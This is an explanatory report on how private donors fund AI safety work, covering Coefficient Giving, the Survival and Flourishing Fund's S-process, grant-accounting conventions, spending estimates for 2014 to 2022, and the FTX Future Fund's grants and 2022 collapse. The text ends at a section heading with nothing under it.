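# Philanthropic funding of AI safety, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, and the recovery

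## Who pays for AI safety work outside the companies, and how a grant is made

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or its developers lose control of it. The companies that build these systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, do some of this work themselves, and a few governments fund more. Outside the companies, private donations have funded most of the field, and most of those donations come from a few fortunes made in technology and cryptocurrency.

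Some of the money goes to technical research, such as the work of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. Some goes to policy work, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI's studies of how states might regulate the technology. Donors also pay for training, because the field is young and short of people. MATS Research, for instance, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. Most of the grant money is spent on salaries, rent and computing time.

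AI safety work outside the companies relies on gifts rather than sales or investment partly because someone who makes a disaster slightly less likely has no customer to bill. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder in the field, which was called Open Philanthropy until that November, argues that competition pushes companies to spend too little on safety, because a company that makes its model more capable collects the reward at once, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on others. As a grantmaker, Coefficient Giving has an interest in this argument, and taxes could fill the same gap. Gifts are also useful where a company would happily pay, because a group that tests or criticises the company's products may not want to depend on its money. The Astralis Foundation, a newer funder, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund's *AI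 Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who is giving in the field.

Two sets of ideas, effective altruism and longtermism, connect most of the early donors. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most with a given amount of money or time. Its donors have funded both cheap, proven measures such as malaria prevention and work on unlikely but catastrophic dangers. Longtermism is the view that what happens to people in the far future matters a great deal morally, and that we should act on this now. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive today, longtermists give heavy weight to preventing human extinction. People can worry about AI without holding either view, and not every donor likes the names.

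### Four funders

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, intend to give away the vast majority of the resulting fortune, much of it through their foundation, Good Ventures. They leave most decisions about what to fund to a separate staff. That staff began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of its history it operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By 2025 it was also advising other rich donors, but many outsiders still thought it was Good Ventures under another name. It became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

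Forbes India traces the couple's interest in AI to a $1 million gift to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago, followed in 2017 by $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round. That investment does not count as philanthropic giving, but the couple moved the stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025 and say that any large return will go back into philanthropy.

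Coefficient Giving chooses causes by importance (how many are affected, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other donors already give) and tractability (how much more money would help). Within a cause, its staff look for the grants that do the most good per dollar. In global health, they can quantify the funding bar, which is the least good per dollar that a grant must do to be funded. Forbes India reports that each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe in that way. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that for such causes its staff rely more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking candidates against each other.

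The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019. Its money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was one of the founding engineers of Skype. SFF gathers applications, has a panel judge them and reports the combined judgements to Tallinn, who makes the gifts himself. Moskovitz joined him as a second funder in 2026, so the two wealthiest funders in the field now use the same process.

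The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) relied on donations. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, started it in 2017 for people who wanted to donate to longtermist work without choosing the recipients. In 2022, roughly half of its income came from direct donations and about 40 percent from Open Philanthropy, so adding its grants to Open Philanthropy's counts some money twice. A committee of fund managers chose grants from open applications. The grants were small, often enough to keep one person working for some months. EA Funds, which ran the LTFF, closed it in August 2026 and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with grants that typically run from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*.

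The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of the best-known adherents of effective altruism, and his colleagues funded it with money they had made from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. From February 2022, its small staff made grants directly and through an open call. They also gave chosen outsiders budgets to make grants at their own discretion, a practice known as regranting. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

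### How SFF turns opinions into sums

Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses to recommend grants, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for simulation. The process differs from the usual committee vote, and the sums it produces are easy to misread.

In each round, a panel of recommenders (twelve in 2025) reads the applications. Each recommender states, for every applicant they want to support, how much good the first dollar would do and how fast the value of further dollars falls, down to the point where one more dollar would be worth nothing. Economists call this a marginal utility function.

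Suppose a recommender values the first dollar to a laboratory at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $500,000, and values the first dollar to a policy group at 6. All her money goes to the laboratory until it has $200,000, when its next dollar is also worth 6. Any further money is split between the two. Her values are compared only with each other, so she cannot gain influence by writing 1,000 where a colleague writes 10.

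The funder also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct the first dollar and how soon that value falls to zero as the amount grows. A program then allocates the money in steps of about $1,000. At each step, it finds the recommender the funder currently values most, gives the money to the applicant that recommender currently values most, and lowers both values. The recommenders see one another's numbers, discuss them over several meetings and revise them. The funder then has the final say over every grant.

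Under this method, one recommender's enthusiasm counts for more than mild approval from the whole panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the design favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, and that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion. The effect can be large. The 2025 round had six recommenders on a Main Track and three each on a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, the Main Track's recommendations came to $46,000 and the Freedom Track's to $1,561,000, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

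A process that needs only one believer to fund a project lets through more of that person's mistakes, but a committee that averages its opinions tends to pass over strange projects, some of which may be the valuable ones. SFF hedges slightly by adding an artificial recommender whose curves are the average of everyone's. In 2025, that average directed about a tenth of the money.

Rounds are slow, so SFF also makes Speculation Grants. According to Manifund, about forty people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, from which they can approve a grant without waiting for the panel. If the panel later recommends a larger sum for the same applicant, SFF subtracts the amount already granted.

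### One grant of $3 million, counted several ways

In this invented example, a research non-profit in California wants $3 million to employ six people for three years, and it answers one of Coefficient Giving's occasional open calls in January 2026. Most grantees don't apply this way, because staff find them and approach them first. The stages below come from Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

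An investigator talks to the group and checks with senior colleagues that the idea is worth pursuing. She then examines exactly what the six people would do, what might go wrong, and what the group would do with a smaller or larger sum. An ordinary investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, while a multi-year grant usually takes four to six months. In July she sends a written case to senior staff, who approve it within two weeks.

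The non-profit still has no money and no legal promise of any. The company that employs most of Coefficient Giving's staff generally does not pay grants. It recommends them to a body that does, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks and makes its own decision. Even so, more than 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient Giving's staff have conditionally approved have been paid, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request.

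In August the paying body signs an award agreement for $3 million over three years. This promise of the full sum is the commitment, whether or not any money has been paid. In September the non-profit receives $1 million, which is a disbursement. (The median wait in 2024 was 22 days for an American non-profit and 76 for a university abroad.) The second million arrives in September 2027 and the last in September 2028. The investigator checks in about every six months. If the award is for a specific project, the group must return any money it has not spent or contracted to spend by the end date.

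How much did the funder give in 2026? It depends on the event that one counts.

| Year | Counted when promised | Counted when paid | Counted when the grantee spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $3.00 million | $1.00 million | $0.33 million |
| 2027 | 0 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 2028 | 0 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| 2029 | 0 | 0 | $0.67 million |

Each column adds up to $3 million, and all three are correct. But someone who read only the first would see funding jump in 2026 and fall sharply in 2027, even though the same six people kept the same jobs at the same pay. Real grants raise the same problem. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. This can be counted as $25.6 million in one year or about $8.5 million in each of three years. Some funders pay a multi-year grant all at once, so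 the first two columns match and only the third is spread over several years.

In most writing about philanthropy, and above, "committed" refers to money the funder has promised. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* instead uses "formally committed" for money that the grantee has spent or signed a contract to spend.

Publication adds another delay. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff consider creating a public page once a grant is approved, but a backlog or a wait for the grantee's own announcement can hold it up. The latest year in a grant database therefore tends to look smaller than it will a year later.

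With SFF, the gap between recommendation and payment is wider. It recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, of which only $6.15 million had already been paid, as Speculation Grants. Another $18.42 million was awaiting distribution. Nearly all the rest, $9.71 million, was in matching pledges, which the funder pays only if other donors also give. All of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000, apart from an earlier Speculation Grant of $215,000, depended on outside donations in this way. SFF can also withdraw a recommendation after announcing it. In October 2026 it withdrew one three days after publishing it, though the recipient had already received a Speculation Grant.

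These differences matter most when a funder fails. If the hypothetical non-profit's funder went bankrupt in January 2027, a list of commitments would still show $3 million, but the non-profit would have received only $1 million. It would have six people on its payroll, and leases and contracts that assumed the other $2 million would arrive.

### Timeline

- 2014: The partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures takes the name Open Philanthropy.
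- 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent in June. The Centre for Effective Altruism starts the LTFF the same year.
- 2019: SFF begins, with Tallinn as its main funder.
- 2022: The FTX Future Fund opens in February and ends with FTX's bankruptcy in November.
- 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving on 18 November.
- 2026: EA Funds replaces the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin, its head, announces on 11 August in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

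## What grant records show of spending from 2014 to 2022

Nobody kept accounts for the whole AI safety field between 2014 and 2022. Every total for those years comes from someone who chose which organisations or grant databases to add up, decided what counted as AI safety, and estimated the rest. The totals show spending growing from less than $2 million in 2014 to around $100 million in 2022. They are much less reliable for any one year than for the overall trend, because a single large grant can double or triple a year's figure.

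### Two early estimates

The oldest series is the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). It adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that a system far more capable than people wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. If only some of an organisation's projects fit, it counts a share of the budget. Where possible, it counts money when the work happens rather than when a donor announces a grant. It leaves out research on related problems, such as making software verifiable, that was done for other reasons.

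In 2014 almost the whole field consisted of two organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which together spent $1.75 million. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some AI safety programme. Companies spent about $1.6 million of the 2016 total on their own research, and everyone else spent roughly $5 million.

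Many of the newcomers in 2016 had grants from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, to which Elon Musk had given $10 million in 2015. That gift alone is three times the Centre's figure for the whole of 2015, because the Centre counted the money in the years it assumed grantees spent it. Since grants take months to get through a university's bureaucracy, it assumed that the institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37 percent of their money in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. It took these percentages from aggregate data, so they will be wrong for many individual grants.

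On 1 February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism published a forecast of $10.5 million in AI safety spending for that year, though people often quote it as "about $9 million in 2017". The Centre called its 2017 data "a very loose guess" and had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. The $9 million figure probably comes from the individual budget lines, which add up to about $10.1 million with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and $9.1 million without it. The Centre for Effective Altruism had no 2017 budget for that organisation and assumed $1 million.

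The usual figure for 2019 is $40 million, from a report by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that effective altruists spent $416 million across all causes that year, about a tenth of it on AI.

80,000 Hours based this estimate on what donors gave. It averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019 and made some small adjustments. It then guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to longtermist causes and to building the effective altruism movement, and divided that sum among the causes based on its impressions. It left out donors who did not give as part of effective altruism. It warned that all the figures were extremely rough and that it had not checked them with the people involved.

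Averaging was a sensible way to handle a funder that makes a few huge grants lasting several years, but it makes the $40 million closer to a typical year's giving around 2018 than to the actual amount given in 2019. Comparing it with the $10.5 million for 2017 also doesn't show that the field quadrupled in two years, because the 2017 figure measures what organisations expected to spend, while the $40 million measures what donors promised.

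### Adding up the databases

An overview compiled in 2023 and updated since then adds up the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the FTX Future Fund. It is meant to cover work on severe risks from advanced AI, and leaves out topics such as privacy, fairness and the effect of AI on jobs. It subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. Its main series covers the large funds, so it misses most small funds and individual donors, along with universities and companies.

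The overview puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2022 at about $73 million. An early copy of Open Philanthropy's own list has 47 grants from that year under the label "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and they add up to $72.3 million. So the overview's figure is in effect the sum of everything Open Philanthropy put under that label. This includes policy work as well as research, for example $4.8 million to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A separate count of technical research alone, excluding work on testing models, gives $62.1 million for the same year.

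SFF granted about $7 million for AI safety in 2022. Of this, $4.1 million went to four recipients, including $2.2 million to the Alignment Research Center and $1.3 million to Redwood Research. The LTFF granted about $10 million for all purposes, and the overview estimates that half of it was for AI safety.

The table below shows the funders' totals alongside the two early estimates. "Gap" marks a year without a separate total, and a dash means the fund did not yet exist. "At least" marks a year for which the table counts only one large grant.

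| Year | Whole field, early estimates | Open Philanthropy | SFF | LTFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | gap | – | – |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | gap | – | – |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | gap | – | – |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | at least $30 million | – | gap |
| 2018 | gap | gap | – | gap |
| 2019 | $40 million (average of 2017–2019) | at least $55 million | gap | gap |
| 2020 | gap | gap | gap | gap |
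| 2021 | gap | at least $11 million | gap | gap |
| All years to 2021 | | about $217 million | $10–16 million | $0.7–2.7 million |
| 2022 | | $72.3 million | about $7 million | about $5 million |

The row for all years to 2021 shows each funder's running total in the overview minus the overview's figures for 2022 and 2023. SFF and the LTFF have ranges because the original and updated versions of the overview give different results. The LTFF's higher figure is almost four times its lower one, so neither is much use, though the sums are too small to affect the field's total.

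Open Philanthropy gave $217 million from 2015 to 2021, an average of $31 million a year. In 2022 it gave more than twice that average. But even this comparison depends on the timing of a few very large grants.

### What one grant does to a year

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI. The Centre for Effective Altruism had forecast that the entire field would spend $10.5 million that year, including about $450,000 on safety research at OpenAI, which assumed one and a half researchers at $300,000 each. The 2017 total is $40 million if the whole grant replaces the $450,000, $20 million if the grant is spread over three years, and still $10.5 million if the field gained only OpenAI's safety staff from the grant.

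Spending was even more lopsided in 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies how technologies such as AI affect national security. That grant alone exceeds the $40 million that 80,000 Hours estimated for the whole field. Averaged over 2017 to 2019, the OpenAI and CSET grants come to $28.3 million a year. If 80,000 Hours counted both grants entirely as AI spending, its estimate leaves about $11.7 million a year for all other grants from all donors.

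With that figure as the base, one can work out 2019 again:

| How the two large grants count | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|
| CSET's grant in full, in the year of the promise | $67 million |
| OpenAI's grant over three years and CSET's over five | $33 million |
| Neither grant | $12 million |

The highest total is more than five times the lowest, though all three include the same smaller grants. The last row was probably the most informative for a research group looking for money in 2019, because such a group could not apply for CSET's $55 million.

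By 2022 no single grant dominated to this degree, but two entries still made up a large share of Open Philanthropy's total for the year. The largest was $14.5 million for a set of projects on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems, and the next was $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on trends in AI. Without them, the total falls from $72.3 million to $44.5 million.

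*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis of 107 grants, fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds a rise of $9.3 million a year in 2020 dollars. The line accounts for only 42 percent of the variation in the totals. The uncertainty in its slope implies that a typical year missed the line by about $26 million, nearly three years' worth of growth. If funding had had no trend, seven totals this scattered would still produce a slope at least as steep, up or down, about one time in nine. Other evidence makes the growth hard to doubt, but these seven totals would not establish it on their own.

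Very large grants are also a normal part of how this funder gives. Its median AI safety grant was about $265,000, but a small number of much larger grants raised the mean to about $1.7 million. According to *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, the sizes may follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. If so, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The ratio here is 6.4, so σ would be about 1.9 and roughly one grant in 140 would be $30 million or more. Open Philanthropy counted more than 240 grants in its AI programme by May 2024, so one or two as large as OpenAI's would be expected.

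### What the databases miss

Counting grants by label causes the largest errors. For 2022, it leaves out 44 grants that Open Philanthropy made under the label "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". These were worth $72.5 million, slightly more than its 47 AI grants that year. Some of this money clearly paid for AI safety, including $2 million for BlueDot Impact's training and $7.8 million for EA Funds to grant onwards. Other grants had only a loose connection to AI, such as $3 million for marketing 80,000 Hours.

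The labels on grants also vary between records and over time. The early copy of Open Philanthropy's list puts its 2022 Century Fellowship under community growth, at $1 million. The Good Ventures database, as it stood in spring 2024, labels the same fellowship both AI and longtermist, at $1.6 million. Good Ventures also listed the June 2023 grants for MATS under AI but the November 2023 grants for the same programme under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so anyone who counted only grants labelled AI would conclude that support for MATS had stopped.

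Grant labels can differ between a single funder's website and its data file. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* reports that only 3 grants in the downloaded database had the AI label, compared with 107 on the website.

Funders also revise old entries. Open Philanthropy's *AI Funding for Individuals*, a February 2022 grant, lists $113,372 for people working or studying in the field, but Open Philanthropy changed the amount in March 2023. Between the early list and the spring 2024 database, the grant to the Center for a New American Security grew from $4.8 million to $5.1 million, and the date of a grant for MATS moved from April to June.

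For July to December 2022, the early list has $29.9 million of AI grants and the later Good Ventures database has $29.2 million, a difference of 2 or 3 percent. The individual entries differ more. Four grants worth about $311,000 appear only in the database, perhaps because they were published late. Nine grants worth $1.4 million appear only in the early list, possibly because a body other than Good Ventures paid them. These errors nearly cancel out here, so such revisions are a minor problem for a yearly total but a serious one for anyone tracing a particular grant.

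Some entries have no award date. For example, Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists an undated $7.5 million for "Support for Career Development and Transitions" under global catastrophic risks. Anyone totaling grants by year has to exclude it or guess the year.

The running totals also do not match. Open Philanthropy put its AI programme's total at more than $370 million by May 2024. The overview's total is $336 million, apparently to the end of 2023, and the AI grants that Good Ventures dated January to April 2024 add only $11 million, leaving at least $23 million unexplained. Late entries or a broader definition of the programme could plausibly explain the gap, and either would mean that the yearly figures are somewhat too low.

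Gifts from individuals are harder to find, because people who give directly to charities don't publish grant databases. Members of Giving What We Can, who pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. About a tenth of that went to longtermist charities, and perhaps $1 million to AI safety, so small donors change the totals very little.

Large donors can change these totals greatly. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The anonymous gift alone was about as much as SFF had given to AI safety in its first three years, even on the higher estimate. The same year the Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation valued at $665 million, three times the total Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety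 up to then. The overview is the most complete tally of the period, but its chart leaves out this donation, the largest of the period. The omission is reasonable because the institute also works on other dangers and did not spend the money that year.

### 2022 without the Future Fund

Open Philanthropy's AI-labelled grants and all grants from SFF and the LTFF total about $84 million for 2022. This total doesn't count Open Philanthropy's support of the LTFF twice, because Open Philanthropy put that money under its community label. Given the late additions and upward revisions, $85 million is a fair lower estimate.

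An upper estimate depends mainly on how much of the community money was for AI safety, which no record shows. Excluding the $7.8 million for EA Funds, to avoid possibly counting LTFF grants twice, leaves $64.7 million. Counting half of that, about $32 million, would be generous, since the label also covers book translations, general student groups and career advice. Adding this and about $2 million from individual donors brings the total to nearly $120 million.

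The best estimate for 2022 is therefore $85 million to $120 million, with the lower half of that range more likely. It covers commitments made during the year, including some for work lasting until 2024 or later, and would omit a large anonymous gift. Every $10 million that the Future Fund granted for AI safety equaled 8 to 12 percent of this estimate.

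## What the FTX Future Fund promised and granted in 2022

On 28 February 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. That $100 million was about as much as all other private donors gave for AI safety in 2022, but the fund planned to spread its money across many causes besides AI, including preventing biological catastrophes, improving institutions, economic growth, great-power relations and effective altruism itself.

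Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan ran the Future Fund at the start. Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy. The fund's major donors were Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. It had no specialist staff for AI or any other area. When a reader asked what the fund would add to Open Philanthropy, Beckstead replied that the two had very similar worldviews and that his fund's work was "highly continuous" with the older funder's. He hoped new ways of giving would start projects that would not have happened otherwise. The fund's main goal for 2022 was to find out whether they did, beginning with an open call and a regranting programme.

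### The open call

Anyone could apply for any amount until 21 March. The FTX Future Fund published a long list of projects it wanted someone to start, kept the application form short and promised to decide most cases within 14 days. More than 1,700 applications arrived in three weeks. The fund's June update, its first public account of its grants, reports that the fund approved 69 of them, or 4 percent, for about $26 million.

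Initial reviewers scored each application out of ten and gave a fifth of them 6 or more. The fund supported 18 percent of those, which accounted for about 60 of the call's 69 grants. Staff spent a lot of their time debating borderline cases, and the process took about twice as long as they had hoped. They thought they could do more than twice as much good per hour with their other activities, and they had no plans to repeat the call in the next couple of months.

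They were also disappointed in who applied. The fund had hoped to attract company founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications it liked came from people inside the movement or already working on these problems. One reader objected that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a new organisation. Another only heard about the fund in mid-April, despite following Bankman-Fried on Twitter. These are good objections, because the test was too short to show whether few outside founders were willing to apply or whether they hadn't had enough notice.

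### Regranting

The second method let outsiders choose grants. The FTX Future Fund invited 21 people to be the first regrantors, typically with budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars that would expire after about six months. A regrantor found a person or project and recommended a grant. The fund's staff then checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the fund's charitable status, and paid the recipient if they approved. Staff were less inclined to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, since the aim was to find new ones. The fund paid regrantors based on how much they granted and how well, and kept their names private.

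In early April the programme grew to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000, and the fund set aside over $100 million for them. It also recruited several dozen "grant recommenders", who had no budget but whose suggestions the fund deferred to to some extent. The fund assigned people to the two positions partly at random to compare the roles.

Staff usually reviewed a regrant within 72 hours. In one case a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down an offer from a law firm. An ordinary Coefficient Giving investigation would probably have taken longer than he had to decide.

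By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had spent all their money and received more. The 11 largest grants and investments accounted for $23 million, and the 110 smallest for about $2 million in total.

The fund liked regranting best. It thought that it would not have heard of most of these projects otherwise, and that it would have been happy to make about 80 percent of the grants by value without deferring to the regrantor. If both were true, the regrantors were useful mainly because they knew people the staff did not, and much less because they judged projects differently. The fund also reported that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. A reader asked whether the comparisons of value per hour counted the regrantors' own hours. The answer matters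 a good deal because the programme had moved most of the searching and assessing from a handful of employees to more than 100 part-time regrantors.

The fund made all of these assessments itself, less than four months after the first grants, when hardly any of the projects had results. It planned a proper review for October.

### From $132 million to $160 million

The June update put the total at about $132 million across 262 grants and investments. The fund rounded the amounts below, so the columns don't add up exactly.

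| Method | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

Despite the emphasis on decentralised giving, the fund's own staff chose where more than half of the money went, through 25 grants outside either experiment. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, itself a grantmaker, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a vaccine company. The fund expected that other donors would have paid for the best of these anyway, so part of the $73 million probably replaced other donors' money rather than adding to it.

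By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). It had passed its annual minimum before mid-June, but its grantmaking then slowed from almost $40 million a month to about $11 million. The open call had ended, and the fund had already made some of its largest grants. At the slower pace, it would have awarded a little over $200 million by the end of the year, well short of $1 billion.

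Other published totals measure different things. The EA Forum wiki entry *Future Fund* gives around $100 million, which is close to the sum of the grants the fund had listed publicly by late July and may come from that list. Gamboa (2022) reports $190 million for the FTX Foundation and related non-profits, including causes that the Future Fund did not support. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) mistakenly describes a plan to spend $1 billion at $100 million a year. The launch announcement gave both figures for 2022 alone.

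### How much of it was for AI safety

*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article relaying *New York Times* figures, says the fund earmarked $30 million for AI safety. The fund's own figure in June was $20 million for "Artificial Intelligence". One way to check both figures is to go through the grants individually.

An archived copy of the fund's public list from late July has 112 entries worth $91.3 million. For 31 of them, the description is plainly about making AI safe, or about studying its risks and training people to work on them:

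| Recipients | Entries | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, for its research assistant Elicit | 1 | $5.00 million |
| University researchers | 7 | $4.04 million |
| Courses, camps, coaching and teaching materials | 5 | $1.14 million |
| Prizes and competitions | 6 | $0.63 million |
| Individuals' research and study | 6 | $0.23 million |
| Surveys, risk modelling, a book and other projects | 6 | $1.15 million |
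| Total | 31 | $12.19 million |

Ought accounts for 41 percent of this total. Its research tool, Elicit, is built on a language model. The fund argued that Ought was learning how people could supervise an AI system's reasoning step by step, which might help keep more capable systems under control. Someone who regards Elicit mainly as a useful product would exclude the grant, reducing the total to $7.2 million.

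Seven more entries, worth $2.5 million, are partly about AI or only loosely about safety. The largest is $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for work on skilled immigration and AI policy. Another is $500,000 for Public Editor, which uses machine learning to label misinformation in news articles. A third pays student interns at a technology publication to write about AI safety, meat substitutes and biosecurity. Counting all seven in full brings the total to $14.7 million.

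That is still well below the fund's $20 million, but grants missing from the July list can explain the gap. In June the fund counted one staff-chosen AI grant of about $5 million, and nothing on the list matches it. The fund also counted 60 AI regrants worth $11 million, while the clear cases on the list include only 20 regrants, worth $7.5 million. Many of the other 40 must have been small. The June update mentions more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety, and the public list has no AI grants of that size. Adding the unlisted $5 million and about $3 million of unlisted regrants to the $12.2 million gives roughly the $20 million the fund reported, at least if Elicit counts.

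The $20 million excludes all grants for building the effective altruism community, some of which could also be counted as AI safety funding. In June the fund had $34 million under "Effective Altruism", for conferences, student groups and office space. Some of the people who benefited went on to work on AI safety, but there is no record of how many. Open Philanthropy's community grants raise the same difficulty.

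Grants made after mid-June are harder to reconstruct because the list stops in July and the fund published no second breakdown. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reports $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center that is absent from the July list, so at least one AI grant came later or went unlisted. The fund's total grew by $28 million between mid-June and September. If 15 percent of this went to AI, as in the first $132 million, the AI total reached about $24 million. If all the growth came from regrantors, who had put 35 percent of their money into AI, it reached $30 million. The *New York Times* figure is therefore plausible, but at the top of the range.

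Any of these figures may also include grants that the fund later changed or dropped. One reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people found charities, was on the fund's website on 31 August but later disappeared. All of the figures also count what the fund promised rather than what it paid. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* warns that its figure for the fund, which covers grants up to August 2022, could be too high if many of them went unpaid.

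Even so, $24 million to $30 million was a lot for this field, equal to between a fifth and a third of the $85 million to $120 million that other donors probably committed in 2022. It was at least twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave for AI safety that year, so the Future Fund was the field's second-largest donor after Open Philanthropy. The fund was especially important to new groups and people early in their careers, because its regrantors looked for recipients that established funders had missed.

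### Why the Anthropic shares are a separate matter

Some accounts give a far larger number. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* says that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, and the rest was the Future Fund's $30 million. The investment can't have been part of the fund's own totals, which had reached only $132 million by June.

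When a funder makes a grant, it gives up the money and owns nothing afterwards, and the recipient has to spend it on the agreed work. An investor who buys shares gets part of a company, which may later be worth more or less than the price. The company can generally spend the money on whatever its business needs, and Anthropic needs a great deal of computing power to train and run the models it sells. Anthropic also does a lot of safety research, so some of the $500 million invested in the company surely paid for that. Even a tenth would be $50 million, more than all of the Future Fund's AI grants. But there is no public record of the split, and a total for philanthropy has to leave out companies' own research anyway, whoever paid for it.

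The distinction mattered once FTX failed. The people winding up the company could sell the shares to help repay its creditors, as they later did, but they could recover a grant that a student had already spent on rent only by asking the student to repay it.

The Future Fund supported companies as well as charities and reported "grants and investments" as one sum. On the July list, about $19 million of the $91.3 million bought stakes in companies, mostly biotechnology firms such as HelixNano. None of the 31 clear AI safety entries appears to be an investment, so including investments affects the fund's overall total much more than its AI total.

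### The resignation

The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had fundamental questions about whether the businesses funding the foundation were legitimate and honest. They condemned any deception by FTX's leaders in the strongest terms, but said they did not yet have a full picture of what had gone wrong. Avital Balwit, who had joined the fund that spring or early summer, signed with the original four.

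They also warned that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Another report by Fortune (2022) put this at "most" of the fund's current grants, a stronger claim than the team made. The letter does not state how much money was unpaid or list the grants at risk. The five gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions as private individuals, since they no longer worked for the fund.

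## What the bankruptcy records show of money paid, returned and recovered

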